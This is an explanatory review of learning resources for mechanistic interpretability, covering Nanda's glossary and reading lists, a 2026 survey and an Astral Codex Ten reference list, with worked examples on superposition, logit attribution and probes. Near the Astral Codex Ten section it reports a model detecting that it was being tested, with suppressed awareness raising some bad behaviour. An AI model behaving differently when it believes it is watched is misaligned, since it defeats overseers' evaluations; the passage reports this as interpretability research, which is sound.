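# Glossaries, reading lists and survey papers for newcomers to mechanistic interpretability

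## The vocabulary a newcomer meets and where it was first published

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research in which researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. Engineers design a network's training procedure but do not write down what the network learns, so researchers try to work that out afterwards. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to trying to turn a compiled program back into readable source code.

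*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes separate communities in language processing and computer vision that asked related questions for years before they came together under one name. Much of their shared vocabulary comes from three long web articles published in 2020, 2021 and 2022. About a dozen terms are enough to follow the rest of the literature on a first reading.

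### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network's weights are a large set of numbers that it learns in training and that then stay the same for every input. When the network processes an input, such as a picture or a sentence, it multiplies and adds numbers layer by layer. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input.

Suppose a layer computes 500 numbers for each input. Those numbers are the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of coordinates, for instance "two parts of number 7 and one part of number 31".

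A neuron is one coordinate of an activation space, usually directly after a non-linear function that acts on each number separately. The standard example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains the reason for this restriction. If a layer's output goes straight into more multiplication and addition, one can rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates, so no single coordinate is special. A ReLU prevents this because it clips along particular axes, which researchers call a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes meanings more likely to line up with neurons, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

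The transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each later component reads from the stream, which means it computes something from the current vector, and adds the result back in. A final multiplication turns the vector into a score for every possible next token. The residual stream is therefore a running sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added. It does no processing of its own, and Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021 as a communication channel between layers.

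Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both read from and write to the residual stream. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes how much the current token should draw on itself and on each earlier token, takes a weighted sum of vectors extracted from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the current token's stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a non-linear function to each, and projects the result back into the stream. In the strict sense, "neuron" refers only to these MLP units, not to the coordinates of the residual stream.

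The stream also has to carry the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers together have about 100 times as many.

### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property from a model's activations, such as whether the current word is a noun. Barez and colleagues say probing studies were most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested for syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. A successful probe shows that the information is present at that point in the network, but not whether any later layer uses it.

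Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* (2022) plainly explains how an intervention works: the researcher runs the network, stops once it has computed the activation of interest, edits or replaces that activation, and lets the run continue. Setting the activation to zero is a form of ablation, copying in a value from a run on a different input is patching, and adding a chosen vector to push the output in some direction is steering. If the output changes as the researcher predicted, that is causal evidence, which a probe alone cannot provide.

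### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

The simplest way to explain a network would be to go through its neurons and note what each one detects. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, spent thousands of hours doing roughly this with InceptionV1, an image classifier. They found many understandable neurons, including some that detect curves at a given angle and some that detect dog heads. But they also discussed one neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it was not detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

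A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated concepts. Such neurons make a computation harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections that nobody can examine separately.

Olah and colleagues found a clue to the cause in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector that looks for windows above wheels. The next layer has no comparable car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Since the network had already detected cars cleanly, the mixing could not simply reflect an inability to tell cars from dogs. They called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, since later layers can still tell which one was present as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

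The hypothesis in its later form is that a model represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. A "feature" here is loosely something the model detects or represents, though researchers have proposed several competing definitions. An example with three features and two dimensions shows how this can work.

Three arrows of length one, drawn 120 degrees apart from the centre of a flat plane, each represent one feature. W is the table of numbers whose three columns are these arrows. An input x lists how strongly each feature is present, so (1, 0, 0) means that only the first is present. Multiplying x by W turns the three numbers into two, which give the position of a point in the plane. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, gives three numbers again, each measuring how far the point lies along one arrow. Applying the ReLU to those three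 numbers completes the operation, which is written ReLU(WᵀWx).

Any arrow measured along itself gives 1, and measured along either of the others gives −0.5, the cosine of 120 degrees. The results for four inputs follow directly:

| Input | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | exact |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | right features, half strength |
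| (1, 0.2, 0) | (0.9, −0.3, −0.6) | (0.9, 0, 0) | weaker feature lost |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | everything lost |

When one feature is present, the other two get a false reading of −0.5. This leakage is called interference. The ReLU sets these negative readings to zero, so all three readings are correct even though the features share two dimensions. When two features are present, each lowers the other's reading, and the ReLU cannot correct that. When all three are present at equal strength, their arrows cancel out.

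The scheme therefore works well only when the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1 and occurs independently in a fraction p of inputs. The triangle's total squared error is then 1.5p² + 1.5p³ on average. The alternative, which gives two features perpendicular axes and ignores the third, has an average error of p. If each feature occurs in a tenth of inputs, the triangle's error is 0.0165 and the alternative's is 0.1. The alternative is better once p passes about 0.46. Without the ReLU, the triangle's error is 1.5p + 1.5p², which is worse than the alternative's at every value of p, so the example needs the non-linear step as well as sparsity.

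In their 2022 experiments, Elhage and colleagues generated artificial data with a chosen degree of sparsity, trained small networks of the form ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of adjustable offsets, to reproduce their inputs, and looked at how training arranged the arrows. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, a network trained on dense data kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network kept four, in two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90 per cent it kept all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so they leak positively into each other, at about 0.31, and a ReLU does not remove positive numbers. The networks learned slightly negative offsets that push small leaks below zero, where the ReLU removes them. A purely linear network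 never represented more features than it had dimensions.

This is good evidence that superposition can arise in training without anyone building it in. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the experimenters supplied both the list of features and their sparsity, and no one has such a list for a real model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition either. Two features in two dimensions can be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, so that both neurons respond to both features even though there are no more features than dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists this misalignment as a separate explanation for polysemantic neurons, along with redundancy that arises from noise during training.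 Interference also remains an active research problem. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) treats a version of it that affects weights as a central issue in moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to explaining the model more broadly.

If superposition is common, researchers need some way to recover the arrows from the points. They train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the triangle example with very sparse inputs, nearly all the points lie along three rays from the centre, and a successful SAE would find those rays. Researchers call each dictionary entry a latent to avoid assuming that it is a feature of the original model. The method builds on decades of work on sparse coding, and Barez and colleagues say it reached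 models with billions of parameters in mid-2024.

### Three articles on the web

These ideas first appeared in instalments. Olah and colleagues, then all at OpenAI, published *Zoom In* on 10 March 2020 in Distill, an online journal. It opened a planned series on vision models and rested on three claims: that features are the basic unit of neural networks, that weights connect them into circuits, and that similar features and circuits turn up in different models. (A circuit is, roughly, a part of a network that carries out a particular computation, though definitions of this term also vary.) They called the claims speculative and compared them with three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. The article ends with a glossary of thirteen entries, which leaves out "superposition" even though the article had just introduced the word in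 this sense.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* followed on 22 December 2021, published by a team at the AI company Anthropic on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. It extended the programme to language models, but analysed only heavily simplified transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers. The team considered its lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness. It argued for the name "residual stream" over "embedding", which many people then used for the same vectors. A passage on crowding in the stream also uses the word "superposition", an idea that *Toy Models of Superposition* later treated in full on the same site, on 14 September 2022.

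All three are long and were written for researchers. The 2021 article expresses attention in tensor products and explains the notation in an appendix. Some terms also changed between instalments. In 2020 superposition meant that a circuit spreads one feature over many neurons. By 2022 it meant representing more features than there are dimensions, which could occur even in spaces that have no neurons in the strict sense. *Zoom In* calls a feature that responds to only one thing "pure", while Bereska and Gavves call a neuron of that sort "monosemantic". Still, most of the vocabulary has lasted. In 2026 Barez and colleagues still introduce the field through polysemanticity, features, transformer computation and circuits, followed by core hypotheses that include superposition.

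### Research debt and the guides

Chris Olah, an author of all three articles, had described the newcomer's difficulty before any of them appeared. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter (2017) argued that the less effort an author puts into explaining an idea, the more effort each reader must spend on understanding it. The total effort lost to a poor explanation therefore grows with the audience. Olah estimated that over 100,000 people read his average blog post, and that saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours altogether. He and Carter called the explanatory work that a field leaves undone "research debt". They argued that as this debt builds up, people find it harder to use each other's results, and the field fragments.

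They proposed distillation, which meant reworking ideas to make them easier to think with, including through better notation and abstractions. They considered this work as demanding as the original research and complained that it offered no career path. They also doubted that one person could clear the debt by writing a textbook, since nobody has the energy to polish every idea from scratch.

People who wrote guides to mechanistic interpretability later gave "research debt" as their reason for writing. Nanda, who had worked on the 2021 article, wanted his glossary to "resolve some research debt". He thought the field's papers were mostly well written, but its terms were scattered across them and none was meant as an introduction. His project was close to the one-person effort that Olah and Carter had doubted, and he limited it by linking to other explanations where he could. Two years later,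 Bereska and Gavves cited the 2017 essay for the same purpose, observing that the most accessible introductions were still spread across blog posts and lists.

Newcomers now have three kinds of guide. Glossaries define the terms, and the fuller ones add the intuition behind each. Reading lists and prerequisite guides set out what to study and in what order, often explaining why each item is worth the time. Survey papers organize the research literature by topic and assess it.

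## Glossaries that explain as well as define

Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* came out in December 2022. For many terms, he gives a definition and also explains why the idea matters, how he pictures it and what people tend to get wrong. The web version is about 200,000 characters, the length of a short book.

Nanda had worked with Chris Olah on transformer circuits at Anthropic, and was doing independent research and producing resources to help build the field when Filan (2023) interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. He hoped the glossary would become a "canonical source" for explaining the field's concepts. He suggested that people could look up unfamiliar terms while reading a paper, and that newcomers could read it from start to finish to get a good understanding of the main ideas and results.

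### Six parts and two ways to read them

The text is a nested outline in six parts:

| Part | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability | Features, circuits, superposition, the wider interpretability field, a linear algebra refresher |
| Machine Learning | Tensors, loss functions, optimisers, how models change during training |
| Transformers | The components of a transformer, attention heads in detail, training jargon |
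| Transformer Circuits | Findings from particular papers, such as induction heads |
| Techniques | Patching, ablation and similar methods, a list of "Non-MI Techniques", software |
| Notable Models | Open models such as GPT-2 and BERT, and small ones Nanda trained for interpretability research |

This order suits looking things up better than reading from the beginning. The field's own ideas come first, and the machine learning they depend on comes second. One of the first examples of a circuit involves two attention heads, but the explanation of attention heads comes two parts later. Nanda helps by telling readers to move on when they get confused and to skim his tangents when they get bored. A reader with no background in machine learning would still do better to start with the second part.

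Even there, the pace is quick. The linear algebra section is only a refresher, and it refers anyone who needs to learn the subject to a video series and a textbook. Many entries on techniques link to code, so it also helps to know some Python.

### The entry for "universality"

Nanda's short entry on universality starts with a definition, the hypothesis that the same circuits will show up in different models. He then calls the concept somewhat fuzzy and interprets it to mean that for a given task, type of data and architecture, there is some best or correct solution, and models trained in similar conditions will probably converge on it. He also describes a bolder hypothesis, in which circuits reflect deep principles of how networks learn and there is a finite family of important circuits. Researchers could then describe a language model's training by noting when each one develops. He thinks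 this version is "probably false".

A learner who had only the opening definition could not tell which of these claims a paper was making, and the claims need different evidence. Finding the same circuit in two similar language models would support Nanda's interpretation. It would support the bolder hypothesis much less, because no number of matches between models can show that the list of important circuits is finite.

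The glossary's entry on induction heads gives some of the evidence. An induction head is an attention head that helps a model continue repeated text. Suppose a passage mentions James Bond and "James" appears again later. An earlier head has recorded, at the position of "Bond", that the previous token was "James". At the second "James", the induction head finds the position with that record and raises the score of "Bond" as the next token. Nanda reports that induction heads had been found in every model examined with more than one layer, up to at least 13 billion parameters, and he links to a chart of them in 41 open models.

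That is good evidence for a shared behaviour, but weaker evidence for a shared circuit. Nanda defines an induction head by where it attends and what it predicts. He also describes another way for a model to get the same result, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the first "James" and the later head attends to the position after it. A count of induction heads could include both arrangements. He is more cautious about a larger circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 Small uses to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". At the time, there was little data on whether other models have that circuit.

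### What a one-line definition leaves out

The web book *mechinterp-first-principles* has a more conventional *Glossary*. It contains 48 short entries, each with the number of the chapter that explains the term, and ends with a table of 14 even shorter definitions. It has no entry for universality. The short entries work well as reminders for readers who have the rest of the book at hand, but they are riskier as first explanations because some omit important distinctions.

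The entry for "polysemantic" gives superposition as the cause. Nanda adds that polysemantic neurons can also occur without it, when features don't line up with the neuron axes. Someone who learned only the short definition might find a polysemantic neuron and wrongly conclude that they had found superposition.

*Glossary* describes ablation by setting a component's output to zero as simple, but says it can cause "distribution shift". This is correct, and it helps readers who already know the term. Nanda instead gives the example of an activation that always lies between 100 and 102. Later layers may rely on it as a constant, so setting it to zero could break the model on every task, even if the small variation carries no useful information. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this problem. But if the normal activations all lie on a circle, their average is the centre, which the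 model never normally produces. Remembering these two examples can help a learner recognise the same problem in experiments that neither document mentions.

The longer form also leaves room for a derivation. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers often want to know how much each component of the model contributed to the right answer. *Glossary* has a one-sentence entry for this technique, logit attribution, which describes measuring each component's contribution to one token's logit. Nanda explains why it is usually better to compare two tokens. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and pᵢ is its probability, then

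log pᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

The last term is the same for every token. Adding 10 to all the logits therefore changes none of the probabilities. A component that did this would seem to contribute a great deal to the right answer while having no effect on the prediction. Subtracting the logit of a plausible wrong answer removes the problem:

log p(Mary) − log p(John) = z(Mary) − z(John).

If the logits are 7 and 5, the difference is 2, and the model assigns "Mary" about 7.4 times the probability of "John". The difference leaves out anything that raises both logits equally, such as the model detecting that the sentence needs a name. Because logits are approximately a sum of contributions from the model's components, researchers can still divide the difference among them.

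Even long entries can leave room for misunderstanding. Nanda defines a phase transition as a sudden gain in some capability, for instance during a brief period of training. *Glossary* defines it as the point at which increasing sparsity makes a network switch to superposition. Researchers use the term in both senses, but neither entry mentions the other sense.

### One researcher's opinions

Nanda's longer entries include his own opinions, which he usually labels. He writes "my guess" or "in my opinion", warns readers not to trust him on methods for reducing the number of dimensions in data, and admits he hates a popular way of encoding token positions. Newcomers can safely ignore most of these opinions.

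It matters more when Nanda changes the vocabulary. He coined two terms for superposition, one for spaces such as the residual stream and one for the neurons of an MLP layer, and says so. He also gave the existing term "QK-circuit" a new meaning. He uses it for the product of an attention head's query and key weights, a single matrix that determines how strongly one position attends to another. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the 2021 article he worked on, the term refers to a larger product that includes the model's table of token vectors and so relates tokens to each other directly. For GPT-2 Small, Nanda's matrix is 768 by 768 and the other is about 50,000 by 50,000. He says he prefers his own usage and that it could easily cause confusion. This is a drawback in a document that aims to be canonical, because people who learn the term there will misread the article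 it came from.

Nanda does not label all of his judgements as opinions. He lists probing under "Non-MI Techniques", and a beginner would probably take that heading as settled fact. Barez and colleagues, however, say a probe can become part of a mechanistic analysis if researchers go on to intervene on the direction it finds. Nanda's choice of links also reflects his judgement. He sends readers to his own software library, video walkthroughs and the small models he trained. These were often the most convenient resources available, but they give a beginner one person's route into the subject.

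Opinions can also go out of date while the definitions beside them stay accurate. In 2022 Nanda called reverse engineering a model's weights the "gold-standard of evidence". Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 work by Nanda and others as an example of prioritizing immediate safety interventions over complete mechanistic understanding. The two views are compatible, since the first is about evidence and the second is about research priorities. But someone who read only the glossary would get a poor idea of the approach he recommended three years later.

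### What the 2022 text lacks

The web version has no revision date. Nanda calls it a "janky HTML dump" of a document that he keeps on the outlining site Dynalist, and several of its sentences still break off halfway. It has no entry for the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which became one of the field's main tools soon afterwards. It also lacks several later terms:

- A transcoder is a network that researchers train to imitate an MLP layer using a small number of active latents.
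- A crosscoder learns one dictionary for the activations of several layers at once.
- An attribution graph is a diagram of how latents influenced each other on the way to a particular output.
- An activation verbalizer is a language model that researchers train to describe another model's activations in ordinary language.
- The Jacobian lens finds directions inside a model that make it more likely to say a given word later.

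Nanda's closest entry to any of these is one line on sparse coding, the area of mathematics that SAEs draw on. He does explain superposition, the problem that SAEs try to solve, so readers will understand why an SAE would be useful but won't learn that people have built them.

Entries about particular models and papers have aged fastest. Most of the language models in the last part are small by current standards. A long section covers SoLU, a function that Anthropic researchers put in MLP layers to make neurons easier to interpret, which is not among the 48 entries in *Glossary*. The basic vocabulary has lasted much better. Nanda covers, in some form, nearly all the *Glossary* entries that don't concern SAEs, from the residual stream to path patching. He has none of the seven that do, which include the software for training and exploring SAEs. The 2022 text is still a good place to learn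 how a transformer works and how researchers intervene on one, as long as the reader learns the newer methods elsewhere.

### Definitions inside a survey

The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues covers many of those newer methods, with sections on SAEs, transcoders, crosscoders, activation verbalizers and the Jacobian lens. It has no glossary of concepts, but Appendix A lists mathematical symbols, such as d for the width of the residual stream and z for the list of latent values that an SAE produces. The list is for readers who know the concepts but have forgotten what a letter stands for. They still need to check the context, because λ is the strength of a penalty in most of the survey but a measure of a trained network's complexity in part of another appendix.

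The definitions themselves are in dark blue boxes throughout the main text. Red boxes contain limitations and common misconceptions, and green ones contain examples. The survey is more than 180 pages long, including references and appendices, so this arrangement suits someone reading a whole section better than someone looking up one word. Another appendix pairs a few basic ideas with the experiment that tests each one. A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears without it, which researchers test by ablation. It is sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active, which they test by patching its activation into a run that would not otherwise show the behaviour.

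Barez and colleagues also colour their citations, with orange for formally published work and green for preprints, blog posts and other work without formal peer review. The field published much of its early work on the web, so newcomers would struggle to collect this information themselves. The colours are a more consistent signal than Nanda's "IMO", although they show only whether a work went through review. Barez and colleagues note that green does not automatically mean lower quality.

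### A list arranged by technique

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a very different reference in 2026. He describes it as his own "log and personal reference document" for remembering what everything is. Readers need no mathematics beyond the idea of a direction in space. Its six headings are linear probes, sparse autoencoders, activation verbalizers, natural language autoencoders, emotion vectors and the Jacobian lens. Its coverage hardly overlaps with the older glossary's.

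| Term | Nanda | *Glossary* | Astral Codex Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Long entry | Short entry | None |
| Activation patching | Long entry | Short entry | None |
| Universality | Definition and two readings | None | None |
| Probe | Brief entry | None | Full section |
| Sparse autoencoder | One line on sparse coding | Short entry | Full section |
| Transcoder, crosscoder, attribution graph | None | None | None |
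| Activation verbalizer, Jacobian lens | None | None | Full sections |

Alexander usually explains how a technique works, gives reasons why it doesn't solve the whole problem, and describes a case where Anthropic used it. Many of the cases come from the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model. In one case, researchers used a probe to check whether Mythos could tell that it was being tested, and found signs of this between 8 and 17 per cent of the time. Suppressing that awareness modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour. Alexander points out that nobody knows how much of the awareness the researchers removed, so nobody can tell how the model would behave without any.

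Beginners can also learn from his SAE example not to assume that a latent with an alarming label must cause alarming behaviour. When Anthropic blocked latents associated with security risks and unsafe code, Mythos became more aggressive. Alexander's explanation is that the model had been using them to recognise actions it should avoid.

The section on the Jacobian lens explains the newest method on the list. A derivative measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, and a Jacobian is a table of such derivatives for many inputs and outputs. Applied to a middle layer of a language model, it shows which changes in the activations would make the model more likely to say "France". The result for a single prompt depends heavily on context, so researchers average over about a thousand prompts to get one direction for the word. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude for the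 currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. The direction for "France" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "China", Claude answered with the yuan.

Alexander then connects these directions with access consciousness, the philosophers' term for thoughts that a person can report. He adds that the directions account for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance in a concept's vector, and takes this to mean that most thinking about a concept happens "unconsciously". He is right to qualify this with "if I understand this correctly", because the percentage measures how much of the vector lies in those directions, rather than how much of the model's processing involves them.

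Writing without technical detail also leads to some mistakes. Alexander explains a probe by averaging a model's activations while it thinks about cats. Nanda's much shorter entry includes a step Alexander omits, which is training the probe to separate examples with the feature from examples without it. An average over cat examples alone would include whatever is common to all text. Alexander also says that a natural language autoencoder turns activations into language and then back into "weights". It actually turns the language back into activations, since an autoencoder tries to reproduce its input. This error could easily confuse a newcomer who has just learned the difference between weights and activations.

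He writes for readers who follow AI news and are curious about safety but don't plan to do the research. The list may be the most useful of these documents for them, because it covers current methods and gives as much space to their failures as to their successes. It doesn't explain attention heads, the residual stream or patching, so it wouldn't prepare anyone to read a paper about circuits.

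## Reading lists and prerequisite guides

A glossary explains the words in a paper, but newcomers also need to know which papers to read first and how much of each to read. A bibliography doesn't help much with this, because it gives only the author, title and date of each paper. An annotated reading list ranks the papers, marks which parts to study and which to skip, and adds objections.

Neel Nanda published *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* in October 2022, two months before his glossary. In 2024 he replaced it with *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*.

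### What an annotation tells a beginner

Nanda gives the same advice on reading *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* in both lists. He tells readers to engage deeply with the residual stream, induction heads, and the idea of tracing paths from input tokens to output scores. He puts eigenvalues and tensor products under "Skim or skip", saying they have "the worst effort per unit insight of the paper". Without this advice, a beginner who got stuck on the tensor notation might decide that the whole field was too mathematical for them, instead of skipping the notation and reading on.

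In 2024 Nanda added that he now thinks the article somewhat overstates how fully anyone can understand tiny transformers without MLP layers. He credits the point to another reader and links to critiques. The article is still the only entry under his first heading, so a beginner learns to read it for its way of thinking and to treat its stronger claims with caution.

Some of Nanda's objections rest on evidence that he hasn't published in full. He calls one striking result, that induction heads form at about the same time in training in all models, "somewhat overblown" because in his preliminary experiments the timing seemed to depend on the learning rate and on how the model encodes token positions. A bibliography wouldn't include this criticism, but readers can't check it either. He also tells readers to skip "all the rigour" in the induction heads paper. That is reasonable advice for someone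 who only wants to know what induction heads are, but anyone who plans to build on the paper's claims about what they do would need the parts he recommends skipping.

### The two lists entry by entry

The 2022 list has four headings in order of priority: "What is Mechanistic Interpretability?", "Understanding Key Concepts in the field", "Expanding Understanding" and "Bonus". Its roughly 25 entries include a few that are not papers, such as a code library and an interview with Chris Olah. The 2024 list has about 40 papers under seven headings: "Foundational Work", "Superposition", "Sparse Autoencoders", "Activation Patching", "Narrow Circuits", "Paper Back-and-Forths" and "Bonus". Most of these headings are topics, so their order no longer shows what to read first, and Nanda puts the most important papers in bold instead.

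Ten entries appear in both lists:

| Paper | Subject | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mathematical Framework* | How to break a transformer into parts | Priority 1 | Foundational Work |
| *Toy Models of Superposition* | Superposition in very small networks | Priority 1 | Superposition |
| Induction heads paper | How induction heads form in training | Priority 2 | Bonus |
| Indirect object identification | The "John and Mary" circuit in GPT-2 Small | Priority 3 | Narrow Circuits |
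| ROME | Locating and changing facts in GPT-2 | Priority 3 | Paper Back-and-Forths |
| Logit lens | Turning the residual stream into token scores before the last layer | Priority 3 | Bonus |
| SoLU | A function meant to make neurons easier to interpret | Priority 3 | Bonus |
| *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* | A neuron that seems to mean different things on different datasets | Priority 3 | Bonus |
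| Grokking analysis | How a tiny model does modular addition | Priority 3 | Bonus |
| *Multimodal Neurons* | Neurons in a model of text and images | Priority 3 | Bonus |

Six of the ten moved to "Bonus", Nanda's category for papers that are worth knowing about but not essential. He writes that nothing important has properly built on the induction heads paper or on his own grokking work. *Toy Models of Superposition* was only a month old when the first list came out, and it comes after the induction heads paper in the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the 2022 list. But it is in the top group on Nanda's own site, which suggests that he promoted it later.

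Nanda dropped the other 15 entries. The most surprising omission is *Zoom In*, the first entry in 2022, which he had told beginners to read closely from start to finish. He also dropped nearly everything else on image models, including the work on curve detectors that he had called a "gold standard" of interpretability. He gives no reason for individual removals, but describes the new list as heavily biased towards recent work. Someone who starts with the 2024 list will learn about features and circuits, but won't be referred to *Zoom In*, which set out the programme of studying them.

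The largest new topic is sparse autoencoders, with eight papers, up from none in the 2022 list. Activation patching, which had been part of the entry on ROME, now has six papers of its own. Nanda also added work on steering and on self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for a part that researchers have deleted.

Between the two lists, he kept a note on the 2022 page of 15 entries to add, each with a provisional priority. The 2024 list includes all nine entries he had placed in the top three groups, but only one of the six he had placed in the fourth. His opinion of new papers was therefore fairly steady, and the older ones fell in priority mainly because he had more papers to compare them with.

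### Papers that correct other papers

"Paper Back-and-Forths" collects well-known results along with the work that found problems in them. In 2022 Nanda called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) a strong contender for his favourite interpretability paper by anyone other than Olah. The method changes the weights of one MLP layer. In one example, the edit made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome" and change some of its other answers about the tower to match.

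In 2024 he asks readers to find the flaw for themselves and gives his answer in ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, so that nobody reads it by accident. The answer is that ROME inserts a new fact without necessarily removing the old one. The optimisation rewards the output "Rome", and an edit can achieve that by detecting the tower and strongly boosting "Rome", wherever the model had stored "Paris". Successfully editing a layer is therefore poor evidence that the layer held the original fact.

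Two later papers fit this explanation. Hase and colleagues found no correlation between the layers that were easiest to edit and the layers that mattered in patching experiments. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues showed that an edited model could complete "The Louvre is cool. Obama was born in" with "Rome". Nanda thinks his summaries of both papers are enough for most readers. He still praises ROME's use of patching, the part he told people to study in 2022.

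The other main example is a model that Li and colleagues trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. They could find the state of the board in its activations with non-linear probes but not with linear ones, which seemed to be strong evidence against the idea that models represent things as directions. Nanda then showed that a linear probe works if it is trained to detect the current player's pieces instead of black pieces.

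The reason is easy to see with a little algebra. For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the piece, with +1 for black, is then

c = m × t.

If the activations contain m and t as two directions, a linear probe can read off either one, but no weighted sum of them equals their product. The linear probes in the first paper failed because they looked for c, which is that product. A bibliography would list these as two papers about Othello, and a beginner who read only the first would draw the wrong conclusion about linear probes.

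### What to know before reading

Nanda advises readers of *A Mathematical Framework* to learn to code a basic transformer first. Nanda and Smith's *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites* lists what that requires. They think people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need, and they keep the list short.

Linear algebra gets the most attention among the mathematical topics. Readers should intuitively understand what a basis is (a set of axes for describing vectors), how to change from one basis to another, and how a matrix acts as a map between spaces. They should also understand that a vector space has no single correct basis, which they need to know to follow the argument about which activation spaces have a privileged basis.

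Nanda and Smith list eigenvalues and singular value decomposition (SVD) as bonus topics. SVD breaks any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation (either rotation may include a reflection). HDU CS Wiki, a Chinese-language resource, has a similar list and also treats both topics as optional. By 2025 Nanda was a little stricter, and suggested that learners check they understand SVD and the difference between low-rank and full-rank matrices.

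For example, suppose an attention head reduces each 768-number vector to 64 numbers before it compares two positions. The matrix for the whole comparison is 768 by 768, but it is the product of two thinner matrices, so its rank is at most 64. At least 704 independent directions in the current token's vector therefore have no effect on where the head attends, and SVD finds those directions.

The rest of the mathematics is basic. In probability, the guide covers expected values, standard deviations, normal distributions and log likelihood. In calculus, it covers gradients and the chain rule, which is enough to understand how training calculates each weight's effect on the model's error.

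The programming prerequisites are Python and roughly the first third of a set of 100 exercises in NumPy, a library for working with arrays. In PyTorch, the machine learning library most of these guides use, the goal is to get a linear regression running on a graphics processor in an online notebook. Nanda and Smith warn against going further at the start.

Nanda and Smith cover transformers in the most depth. People who build ordinary machine learning systems can often treat the model as a black box, but interpretability researchers have to know its parts. In their exercise, the reader fills in a template notebook, without copying and pasting, until it contains a working GPT-2 that passes the supplied tests. Nanda and Smith think anyone who can do this basically understands the architecture.

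Nanda's *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* adds a test for each stage. For general machine learning, the learner trains a small network to recognise handwritten digits. For the field's software, they work through a tutorial and check that they understand 80 per cent of the solutions. Reading the glossary is optional, and the goal is to know roughly what 80 per cent of its sections are about. Learners who never feel ready can also use these tests to decide when to stop preparing.

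The shortest route is Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, which he wrote for a weekend hackathon. Participants watch a video about transformers, skim a code demonstration and choose an open problem. Someone could find out this way whether they enjoy the work, but they would still have large gaps in their knowledge.

### A month of basics, then projects

In *Concrete Steps*, Nanda recommended that newcomers spend at least a third of their time on code. After the basics, he offered three routes: working closely on one paper, attempting an open problem, or reading around the field. He expected even those who chose to read to run the models and produce something, such as a blog post or a talk.

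He went further in a September 2025 guide for aspiring researchers, advising learners to spend no more than a month on the basics, whether or not they feel finished. He suggested spending the next two to four weeks on small projects of one to five days each, such as repeating a published result and extending it slightly. Learners can then move up to sprints of one or two weeks. After each sprint, they review what happened and drop the project unless it looks truly promising.

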